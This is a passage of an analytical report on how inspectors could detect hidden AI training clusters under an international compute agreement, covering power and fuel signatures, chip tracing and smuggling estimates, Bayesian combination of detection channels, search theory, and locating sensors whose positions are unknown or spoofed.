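where P is the electrical power, η the share of the fuel's energy that the generator turns into electricity, and h the energy in each unit of fuel. For a 200-megawatt plant with an efficiency of 40 per cent, the fuel has to supply 500 megawatts of heat. The table gives rough quantities for a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. The solar row assumes that panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average.

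| Source of 200 MW | What it needs | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 1.2 million cubic metres a day | Pipeline, turbines, exhaust |
| Diesel | 1.2 million litres a day | About 40 road tankers a day, storage tanks |
| Coal | 1,800 tonnes a day | Trains or ships, stockpiles, chimneys |
| Solar panels | 1,000 MW of panels, plus batteries for the night | About 20 km² of panels |
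| Nuclear reactor | Very little fuel | Reactor building, cooling for about 400 MW of waste heat |

On-site generation also makes the heat harder to hide. The gas plant in the table releases 300 megawatts of waste heat on top of the cluster's 200. Satellites may detect its exhaust, as they did at Southaven.

A nuclear reactor doesn't need daily fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily.

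An operator could hide a cluster more cheaply by putting it inside an existing power station, which Wasil and colleagues list as an evasion technique. The station is already known and already receives fuel. A large coal-fired station uses 5 to 10 per cent of its output to run its own pumps, fans and mills, which is 100 to 200 megawatts for a 2,000-megawatt station. The operator could report a 100-megawatt cluster as part of that consumption. To detect it, inspectors would have to compare the fuel burned with the power delivered and notice that about 5 per cent was missing.

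A private power plant may also attract less attention in future. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make off-grid power normal. The turbines would still be visible in satellite images, but analysts would have more legitimate sites to rule out.

### Counting chips

A chip count works like a power balance. If searchers know how many chips factories have made, they can subtract the ones they have accounted for:

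largest hidden cluster ≤ chips made − chips accounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten applied this to figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips and leave about a million untraced, which they use as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

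This is a loose bound. A million H100s in one place would draw about 2 gigawatts, a tenth of the 20-gigawatt region's power, and a grid operator would easily notice that. They would be much harder to find if they were split into 200 sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one such site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. The total would be nearer 10 megawatts with cooling and everything else included.

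Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. According to Epoch AI, an American research group, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners that it does not list individually. Most of this may belong to smaller cloud companies, which number at least in the dozens. Some belongs to "sovereign AI" projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. These chips are untraced because Epoch has not found public documents about them. A treaty inspector with access to Nvidia's sales records could probably trace many of them quickly.

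Other errors could make the true remainder larger. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Errors for different chips partly cancel in the total, but a 5 per cent error in the 20.2 million total would equal the entire million. The database also covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

Chips also don't start running as soon as they are sold. If the delay is about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The other four million would have been in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a building to be ready. Chips missing from every known data center may therefore not be in a data center at all.

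These totals are now almost a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the cumulative total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A remainder of 5 per cent would then be 2.5 million, well above the capacity of Colossus 2. The upper limit on a hidden cluster's size therefore rises with production unless tracing improves at least as fast.

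### From an owner to an address

This subtraction does not show where the missing chips are. Even for the traced chips, often only the owner is known, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not try to locate them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. American companies often build data centers abroad, so even a complete register of owners would leave the location of many chips unknown.

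Customs records can narrow down the chips' location to a country. An analysis of such records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also expose discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips along that route. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by a recent American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 100,000 chips. The records suggest that these chips went to China, but don't show where in China they are.

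A company's own records can produce a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press accounts. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could fill a large cluster, but the count only rules out those sites as their location. The difference might also have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

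Purchase records do sometimes reveal a location. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese procurement records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These records narrow the chips' location to a campus of a few square kilometres, which is more precise than many of the bearings from a distant station. But these buyers published their purchases, and an operator hiding thousands of chips would presumably buy through companies that don't.

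### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory both because small sites are hard to find and because tracking avoids needless inspections. A rule requiring states to declare every data center above, say, 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings. Most would contain no AI chips, and some would house classified government networks that no state wants foreigners to see. Inspectors admitted to such a building would end up looking for AI chips anyway.

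The AI chip supply chain is also much narrower than the data center industry. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector at a factory gate can record each chip once and follow it to a declared site. This works equally well whether the treaty's limit is 100,000 chips or 16, whereas every method of searching for sites gets worse as the limit falls.

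Tracking chips requires access to the factories that make them, including those in states that make their own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei's campus at Horinger already has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. If China kept inspectors out of the factories that supply Huawei, the count would miss roughly that much capacity or more.

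Chips already sold are the more serious difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most of these when an agreement starts, but smuggled chips are the least likely to be declared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity and enough for six clusters of 100,000 each.

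Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from about 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

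In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, on charges of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, Supermicro's records for those servers end with a false customer. Tracking new chips from the factory would not locate these servers, so somebody would have to look for the buildings they went to, or for people who know where they are.

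Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from both methods, so the disagreement is mainly over which deserves more effort, and when. If tracking works, no new chips reach hidden sites after the agreement begins. Searchers then have to find a fixed stock of chips, which gradually shrinks because AI chips generally wear out after several years.

That stock of chips can become more dangerous before it fails. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, 5,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 45,000 at the start, unless the agreement also slowed research on algorithms. Even if a third of the chips had broken down by then, the rest could do six times as much as the whole cluster could when the agreement began.

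## When agreement between channels counts as evidence

Few of the available channels narrow a site's location to a curve on a map. Most pick out buildings, such as one that stays warm all night or one that uses as much power as a town. Searchers can still combine these observations by assigning each candidate site a probability and revising it as results come in. But the argument for combining observations assumes that their errors are independent, and this assumption matters even more for a list of suspicious buildings than for ranges and bearings.

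### From crossing lines to a probability map

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. For each site,

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

Each L is the likelihood ratio of one observation, meaning how many times more probable the observation is if the site holds a cluster than if it does not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces them. Repeating the calculation for every site produces a probability map.

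Multilateration is a special case. If a station measures a range m with a typical error σ, and the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of that measurement for a source at distance d is proportional to

exp(−(m − d)² / 2σ²)

The likelihood of a position, given one station's distance measurement, is close to zero everywhere except in a narrow ring around the station. Multiplying the likelihoods from several stations leaves a peak where the rings overlap, at the position least squares would give. A bearing produces a narrow wedge instead of a ring, and a time difference produces a narrow strip along a hyperbola.

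Suppose a region has five large buildings per square kilometre. If a station measures the source as 5 km away, give or take 200 metres, the source lies in a ring of about 12.6 square kilometres, which contains about 63 of these buildings. A measurement from a second station, whose ring crosses the first at right angles, leaves two patches that together contain one or two buildings. The second measurement rules out most of the 63 because they have nothing in common except their distance from the first station, so few are also at the right distance from the second. Buildings that stay warm all night often share other traits, so a second kind of observation may rule out fewer of them.

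### One cluster among 50,000 sites

In this illustrative example, a country has 50,000 candidate sites, and exactly one holds a cluster. Searchers look for cooling equipment in visible images, heat in thermal images and large, steady loads in electricity records. Each channel flags 90 per cent of sites with a cluster and 2 per cent of sites without one, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45.

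A flag from a single channel is weak evidence. It raises the odds that a site has an unreported cluster from 1 in 50,000 to only about 1 in 1,100, because each channel also flags about 1,000 sites without one.

Two channels are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a site holds a cluster, one channel's result gives no information about the other's. If all three channels meet this condition, their ratios multiply to 91,125. The odds that a site with three flags holds a cluster are then 91,125 to 49,999, or a probability of about 65 per cent. On average, 0.4 sites without a cluster would get all three flags, and the cluster would get them with a probability of 73 per cent.

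At the other extreme, the same 2 per cent of innocent sites trigger false alarms in every channel. The second and third channels then add nothing, because the roughly 1,000 innocent sites that pass the first test also pass the other two. A site that passes all three has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the cluster.

A single site with three flags looks the same whether the channels' false alarms are independent or share a cause, but searchers who examine the whole country can count the sites that all three channels flag. They should find about one if the channels are independent. If they find several hundred, the false alarms must have a common cause.

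### Separate instruments with a shared cause

Real channels fall between these extremes. A site's cooling equipment and heat output both depend on how much power it draws, so a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, such as the one in SatVu's thermal image, can trigger all three channels.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that combining power records with images of buildings narrows the list of candidates more than either does alone. They are right that the list would get shorter, because some buildings with large chillers do not run them all night. But it would shrink by less than it would if the two channels were independent, as they describe them. The instruments are separate, since a cloud that blocks a camera has no effect on an electricity meter, but an innocent site that triggers one channel is much more likely than an average site to trigger the other.

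To see how much less, suppose some innocent sites are lookalikes, which trigger each channel 90 per cent of the time, as a cluster does. The other innocent sites trigger the channels independently and slightly less often than before, so that each channel still flags 2 per cent of innocent sites overall.

| Lookalikes among the 50,000 sites | Innocent sites that pass all three tests | Chance that a site that passes is the cluster |
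|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 65% |
| 10 | 8 | 9% |
| 100 | 73 | 1% |
| 500 | 365 | 0.2% |
| False alarms always coincide | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ten lookalikes reduce the probability from 65 to 9 per cent, and the United States alone has many more cryptocurrency mines than that. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem, because each channel's false alarm rate is 2 per cent in every row.

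Bayes' rule still works when channels share a cause, but each new likelihood ratio must compare clusters with innocent sites that have already triggered the earlier channels. With 100 lookalikes, the first flag multiplies the odds by 45, the second by about 9 and the third by only 1.2.

Engineers who combine reports from several sensors face the same difficulty. *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) credits Tenney and Sandell with proving that sensors with conditionally independent observations should decide by likelihood ratio, and Chair and Varshney with deriving the best way to combine those decisions. According to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), when sensors' decisions are correlated, the optimal rules in earlier work also require some knowledge of how the sensors behave together. For data centers, getting that knowledge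 would require running every channel on the same large sample of sites without unreported clusters and counting how often the false alarms coincide, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

Shared causes produce joint misses as well as joint false alarms. Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, carried two flight recorders, each with an acoustic beacon. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that a beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a crash. A ship passing within 1.7 km had a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, but only a 72 per cent chance if the impact affected both in the same way. They thought the second case more likely because the beacons may have been mounted close together, and settled on a weighted average of 77 per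 cent.

### Evidence that does not depend on megawatts

To tell a cluster from a cryptocurrency mine, searchers need a channel that responds to something other than total power. One possibility is the swing in power that training causes about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. Its frequency drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. In their simulations, the detection rate of such a test fell from 98 to 23 per cent as the drift increased.

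They used a Viterbi tracker instead, an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a wandering signal through noise. When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 96. In the example with 100 lookalikes, a site that has already triggered the other three channels has a 1 per cent chance of being the cluster. If the lookalikes triggered the rhythm test only 1 per cent of the time, a positive result would raise that chance to about 49 per cent. Another measure of total power would leave the chance at 1 per cent.

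The 1 per cent false alarm rate may not apply to smelters or mines, because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on simulated data centers running finished models. They also warn that regular batches of requests or an oscillating power controller could trigger the test. The meter has to be on the site's own supply, so this method can only check sites that searchers already suspect.

Repeating the test does not necessarily add independent evidence either. A faulty controller could trigger the test in nearly all of a day's 288 five-minute periods, so multiplying the odds by 96 for each one would be a mistake. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's results using a statistical test that raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. They acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated, for example because a background load persists for weeks, and recommend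 calibrating the test on that facility's own records.

Reports from people can also distinguish a cluster from a smelter, since a smelter's workers would have no reason to report racks of AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. But these three are not fully independent of each other, because each becomes less effective if only a few loyal people know about the project.

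Teague and colleagues expect that satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would be more likely to reveal an underwater data center during construction or maintenance than while it was running undisturbed. Cable-laying ships and transformer hum are separate evidence, but an offshore wind farm produces both, so the two together don't distinguish it from a data center. Frequent repair visits might be more distinctive, since training hardware needs a lot of hands-on maintenance.

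### All three flags, or any one

Searchers also have to decide how many flags make a site worth pursuing. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the usual voting rules, which require a flag from all n sensors, from at least k of them, or from any one. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the 50,000 sites if the channels miss clusters independently.

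| Rule | Chance of catching the cluster | Innocent sites flagged, independent channels | Innocent sites flagged, 100 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flags | 73% | 0.4 | 73 |
| At least two | 97% | 59 | 146 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 2,940 | 2,780 |

Requiring flags from all three channels gives the shortest list of sites but misses the cluster more than a quarter of the time. Accepting a flag from any one channel almost never misses it but leaves thousands of sites to check. Lookalikes make the three-flag rule much less useful but barely affect the one-flag rule, because its false alarms are mostly ordinary buildings that trigger a single channel.

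Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that a facility that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an abnormal amount of power, and vice versa. That is a good reason to list sites flagged by either channel, but doing so makes the list longer. Their argument that two channels narrow the list applies only if searchers require both flags, in which case they miss any cluster that triggers just one.

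The right rule for flagging sites depends on what will be done about them. An inspectorate with access rights could visit 59 sites, or even 146. A state considering a missile strike would want far more certainty than three flags provide, since even with fully independent channels, a site with three flags has about a one in three chance of having no unreported cluster.

Voting also discards information, because a faint warm patch counts the same as a very hot one. If each channel provides a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no, very strong evidence from one can outweigh a result just below the detection threshold in another. Such "soft" rules perform better, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach*, but require more communication between the sensors and the center that combines their results.

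### Using a cheap channel to direct an expensive one

Searchers usually use a cheap channel with wide coverage to decide where to use an expensive one with narrow coverage, rather than applying every channel to every site. This practice is called cueing. During the Cold War, the US Navy's SOSUS microphones picked up Soviet submarines at long range, and aircraft then dropped sonobuoys to detect them again and fix their positions, according to Samuelson's *Search Theory*. Mining companies similarly look for promising geology, test it with small explosions and drill only if the results are encouraging.

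Koopmanschap and Barten see satellites as a first filter for finding data centers, and ground sensors for sound, vibration and radio emissions as a way to confirm suspicions. Software can do part of the satellite search over large areas. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab led the creation of a global dataset of heavy construction in satellite images, which developers can use to build and test such software.

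Suppose a ground visit costs $10,000. Visiting all 50,000 sites would cost $500 million, but visiting only the 1,000 or so that one satellite channel flags would cost $10 million. However, there is a 10 per cent chance that the satellite misses the cluster, in which case nobody visits it. A looser first filter that detected 99 per cent of clusters and flagged 10 per cent of sites without one would require 5,000 visits, costing $50 million.

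Cueing, or using one channel to choose which sites the other checks, produces the same final list as using both channels everywhere and keeping only the sites that both flag. It therefore saves money but adds no evidence. It works best when the two channels respond to different causes. If an aircraft with a thermal camera checks buildings that look warm from space, it will mostly confirm that they are warm rather than show whether they house a training cluster.

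### Where to search first

Search theory deals with how to divide limited effort between places. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed it for the US Navy in a 1946 report, and Koopman (1957) completed a series of three open papers on the subject. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) reduces the basic idea to one formula:

chance of success = chance that the object is in the area × chance of detecting it if it is there

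Koopman assumed that a searcher covers an area more or less at random, so that some tracks overlap. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the resulting chance of detection as

d = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

where A is the area, L the length of the searcher's track and W the effective width of the strip the sensor covers. When the total area swept, WL, equals A, the chance of detection is 63 per cent.

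Suppose a hidden cluster has a 60 per cent chance of being in a province of 10,000 square kilometres and a 40 per cent chance of being in one of 40,000. An aircraft can sweep 10,000 square kilometres. Spreading the flights evenly over both provinces gives an 18 per cent chance of success, while concentrating them on the smaller province gives 38 per cent. It is best to search only the smaller province until the aircraft has swept about 17,900 square kilometres there. At that point, the remaining probability per square kilometre is the same in both provinces, and further flights should be divided so that it stays equal.

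Planning a search one stage at a time works as well as planning it all at once. Engler describes Koopman's result that the best plan for the total effort is the best plan for the first part followed by the best plan for the rest, assuming the first part fails.

The exponential formula assumes that each additional pass is a fresh chance to detect the object. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) extended the theory to other relationships between effort and detection, because the exponential one does not suit every search. For example, if a data center has no visible fans, a second sharp satellite image will show the same roof without fans.

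The starting probabilities are harder to justify than the formula. Samuelson reports that Koopman objected to subjective probabilities. But Lawrence Stone, who later extended the theory, considers it hard to apply without them. Nobody has a record of past hidden clusters to calculate frequencies from, so any initial map would rest largely on judgement.

Stone and colleagues faced the same problem with Flight 447. They averaged three maps, with weights of 35, 35 and 30 per cent. In the first, every point within 74 km of the last known position was equally likely. The second was based on data from nine earlier accidents, and the third on tracing the drift of recovered bodies back to the crash. Analysts looking for a cluster could weight scenarios in the same way, such as one where it is on a military base and another where it is inside a power station.

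### What an empty search shows

Finding nothing is also evidence. If an area had probability p of containing the object, and the search had a chance d of detecting it there, the probability after an empty search is

p (1 − d) / (1 − p d)

In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard, an area has a 60 per cent chance of containing an object, and a search with a 75 per cent chance of detecting the object if it is there finds nothing. Before the search, the chance that the object was in the area and would be missed was a quarter of 60 per cent, or 15 per cent. The chance that it was outside the area was 40 per cent. These add up to 55 per cent, so the probability that the object is in the area falls to 15 / 55, or 27 per cent.

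The same formula applies when nobody knows whether a hidden cluster exists. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has one, and a search of the whole country finds nothing. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a cluster that existed, the probability that the rival has one falls to 9 per cent. If the search had a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against an undisguised 100-megawatt site but weak evidence against a 3-megawatt one, since Clymer's classifier missed sites of that size.

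Searching again helps only if the misses are independent. If they are, two searches with detection chances of 60 and 70 per cent have a combined chance of 88 per cent. But there might be a 20 per cent chance that a thermal satellite cannot detect a particular cluster at all, perhaps because a river carries away its heat, and otherwise a 95 per cent chance of detection on each pass. Each pass then has a 76 per cent chance of success. Treating three passes as independent would put the chance of missing the cluster every time at about 1 per cent, when it is 20 per cent. If the cluster had a 50 per cent chance of existing before the search, three empty passes would lower that to 17 per cent, not to the 1 per cent that assuming independence would give.

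This kind of blind spot delayed the search for Flight 447. Ships listened for the two beacons for 31 days in 2009 and heard nothing. Two sonar searches in other areas also failed. In 2010, French investigators asked Stone and his colleagues to produce a new probability map. They cut the weight of places the ships had covered to 23 per cent of what it had been. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. The next search found the wreck after a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that the second map rated as highly probable. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal.

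Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area already covered as empty. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that a joint calculation would have allowed for both the possibility that the beacons had failed and the possibility that they had worked but the ships had missed them. A treaty inspectorate could make the same mistake if it ruled out a province because satellites had found no suspicious cooling equipment there.

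## Unknown or false sensor positions

The fourth premise of the argument for crossing observations is that searchers know where each observation was made. They need this to rule out a province or draw a bearing on a map. The premise holds for satellites, but often not for observations from the ground. A spy may steal readings from a substation identified only by a feeder number, in a grid whose layout is secret. A volunteer may give a microphone's position as the nearest village. An informant may describe a loud new building half an hour's drive from home, but refuse to say where they live. A chip may report that it is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen.

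A false sensor position is worse than a missing one because it can lead searchers to a complete but wrong answer, whereas searchers with a missing position know they lack information.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Suppose m stations at unknown places each measure the range to the same n sources, also at unknown places. This gives mn measurements. On flat ground each station and source has two coordinates, or 2m + 2n in all. But the ranges stay the same if the whole map slides east, slides north or turns, so no set of ranges can determine three of those numbers. The number of unknowns that the ranges could determine is therefore

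2m + 2n − 3

Ferranti, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor Networks TDOA Self-Calibration*, use this count for networks that have to work out their own layout, a task called self-calibration. There are enough measurements if mn ≥ 2m + 2n − 3, which is the same as

(m − 2)(n − 2) ≥ 1

So the network needs at least three stations and three sources.

A search for one hidden cluster has only one source (n = 1), so m stations provide m ranges for 2m − 1 unknowns. Ten stations, for example, give ten ranges for nineteen unknowns. Each extra station at an unknown position increases the shortfall because it adds one measurement and two unknowns. A single station has as many ranges as unknowns, but it determines only its own distance from the source.

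If the stations' positions are unknown, their measured ranges alone cannot locate the cluster. For any point on the map, every measurement fits perfectly if each station is placed anywhere on a circle around that point, with its measured range as the radius.

Stations are easier to locate if they can also measure their distances from one another. Even with one source, three stations that exchange radio pulses have six ranges for five unknowns. But covert sensors are easier to discover if they transmit.

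Other kinds of measurement need larger networks, mostly because unknown clock times add to the unknowns:

| Measurement | Unknowns on flat ground | Examples that just meet or exceed the count |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 2m + 2n − 3 | 3 stations and 3 sources |
| Compass bearings | 2m + 2n − 3 | 3 stations and 3 sources |
| Arrival times, with the stations' clocks synchronised | 2m + 3n − 3 | 6 stations and 3 sources, or 4 and 5 |
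| Arrival times, with no clocks synchronised | 3m + 3n − 4 | 4 stations and 8 sources, or 5 and 6 |

Compass bearings fix the map's orientation but not its scale, so the count is the same as for ranges. The numbers rise again in three dimensions. *Localizing Unsynchronized Sensors with Unknown Sources* (2021) calculates that five receivers without synchronised clocks need at least 13 sources.

### Rigid maps

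Having enough measurements doesn't guarantee a single answer. Mathematicians study this problem by treating each measured range as a metal bar and each station or source as a hinge, which together form a framework. *Rigidity of Graphs and Frameworks* (Cruickshank, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as rigid if it can move only as a whole, without changing shape, and as globally rigid if no other shape, apart from its mirror image, has the same bar lengths.

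Four hinges joined by bars into a quadrilateral, with a fifth bar along one diagonal, form a framework that is rigid but not globally rigid. It cannot bend, but someone could take it apart, flip one triangle over the diagonal and reassemble it with the same bars. Similarly, a rigid sensor network may have several possible maps unless it is globally rigid, in which case only one shape is possible.

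Three stations and three sources form a framework that in general cannot flex, according to Kovalev (2022) in *Complete bipartite graphs flexible in the plane*, but it may still have more than one possible shape. Connelly, Gortler and Theran (2021) prove in *Global rigidity of complete bipartite graphs* that getting a single shape requires at least three stations, at least three sources and at least seven stations and sources in total. The difference between a framework that cannot flex and one with a single shape matters more in three dimensions, where four sources and six stations provide exactly as many equations as unknowns but leave up to 38 solutions, according to *Automatic Solver Generator for Systems of Laurent Polynomial Equations* (2023).

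These results assume that the points have no special alignment, which roads and railways can easily create. Suppose all the stations stand along a straight road and all the sources along a railway that crosses it at right angles. A station a km from the crossing and a source b km from it are separated by a range d, where

d² = a² + b²

Adding 1 to every a² and subtracting 1 from every b² changes the map but none of the ranges. Infinitely many maps fit the same ranges, however many stations and sources there are. With three stations, the positions can shift continuously without changing the ranges only if all the stations and sources lie on one conic section, such as an ellipse, a hyperbola or a pair of straight lines. *Dense graphs have rigid parts* (2019) credits this result to Bolker and Roth.

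Even when only one map fits the data, it can be hard to compute. Ferranti and colleagues ran a standard solver on simulated, error-free data from nine receivers and three transmitters. The solver typically ended with errors about twice as large as the coordinates when it started from random positions, but it was almost exact when it started from the answer given by their algebraic method. *A Theory of Network Localization* (Aspnes, Eren and colleagues, 2004) shows that no efficient algorithm can solve every case for networks in which each sensor measures only its near neighbours, unless a widely held assumption about computational complexity is wrong.

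### Placing the map on the ground

The distances in a globally rigid network determine its shape but not where it is on Earth. Searchers might learn that the cluster is 40 km from one source and 25 km from another without learning which country it is in. Knowing the position of one point stops the map from sliding, but it can still rotate around that point. A second known point stops the rotation but leaves two possible maps, which are mirror images of each other. A third known point, not in line with the first two, shows which map is correct.

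Aspnes and colleagues call such points beacons. They prove that if a network on flat ground has at least three beacons that are not in a line, its measurements determine every position exactly when the network is globally rigid. The distances between beacons count as measured in this result.

Declared data centers and power plants can also serve as beacons, because they give off signals and satellite images show where they are. A station that can measure its range to three of them can find its own position by ordinary multilateration, with the known sources taking the place of stations.

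Suppose sources P, Q and R are at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20), in kilometres. A station at an unknown place measures its ranges to them as p, q and r. Subtracting the equations of the circles in pairs gives

x = (p² − q² + 400) / 40 and y = (p² − r² + 400) / 40

Three stations then have these positions:

| Station | Range to P | Range to Q | Range to R | Calculated position | Range to the hidden cluster |
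|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.00 km | 19.21 km | 9.43 km | (5, 12) | 5.00 km |
| B | 20.00 km | 12.65 km | 17.89 km | (16, 12) | 8.94 km |
| C | 10.00 km | 13.42 km | 16.12 km | (8, 6) | 10.00 km |

The circles around A and B, with the ranges in the last column as radii, cross at (8, 16) and (8, 8). The second point is 2 km from C, but C measured a range of 10 km, so the cluster is at (8, 16).

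Getting these ranges is the hard part in practice. Each station has to tell the known sources apart, and searchers can calibrate signal strength at a declared power plant but not at the hidden cluster. Using arrival times avoids the calibration problem. *Multiple Offsets Multilateration* (2022) finds that three known sources emitting at unknown times are just enough to place three stations with synchronised clocks. Searchers can then locate the cluster from differences in arrival time at those stations.

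The same idea helps with a stolen meter reading. If a smelter announces a shutdown and the load on feeder 14 drops that day, feeder 14 probably serves the smelter. But it can also expose the informant, because driving times from home to three landmarks nearly reveal the home address. Asking how far the building is from the landmarks is safer, because the calculation then doesn't involve the informant's position.

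### How a station's error moves the fix

If a station is a small distance e from its assumed position, its range to the source is wrong by about

e cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the error and the line to the source. An error along the line of sight counts in full, while one across it hardly matters. If the station's error is independent of the measurement error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a typical position error of 500 metres along the line of sight and a typical ranging error of 100 metres, the total is 510 metres. A perfect instrument would reduce that only to 500.

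Dilution of precision, a factor that depends on where the stations are relative to the source, then multiplies the total error. Suppose two stations each measure their distance to the source. With coordinates in kilometres, station A is at (0, 0) and the searchers think B is at (10, 0), but B is really 100 metres further east. If the source is at (5, 5), where the two lines of sight cross at about a right angle, the fix is wrong by about 70 metres. If the source is at (20, 2), almost in line with both stations, the calculation puts it at about (20.1, 0.1), an error of 1.9 km.

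The error can be much larger when three stations are nearly in a line. Suppose stations A and B are at (0, 0) and (20, 0), in kilometres, and the searchers' records put C at (10, 0.1), just north of the line between them, when it is really at (10, −0.1), just south of it. A source at (10, 10) is 10.1 km from C's true position. Measured from C's recorded position, that range fits (10, −10) exactly and misses (10, 10) by 200 metres. The searchers therefore place the source 20 km from its true position, and all three ranges fit perfectly. They probably know which side the cluster is on if the stations are along a border, but they may not if the stations are along a road in the interior. Searchers can also place a station on the wrong side when they locate it from known sources that are nearly in a line, such as power plants along a river.

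The measurements also can't reveal a position error that all the sensors share. Chinese web maps use an official coordinate system that differs from GPS by up to several hundred metres. If volunteers read all their sensors' positions from such a map, their circles will still meet at a point, but the point will be several hundred metres from the cluster's GPS coordinates. A satellite aimed at that point could photograph the wrong building.

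### Forged positions

Satellite navigation signals are weak and have a public format, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. This is called spoofing, and it makes a receiver calculate a false position, a false time or both. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental case at a 2017 navigation conference in Portland. A signal simulator that someone had not shut off properly gave phones within about 10 metres the wrong date or time. In a deliberate test, researchers spoofed the phone giving a driver directions, and the driver ended up as much as 1 km from the intended destination without noticing.

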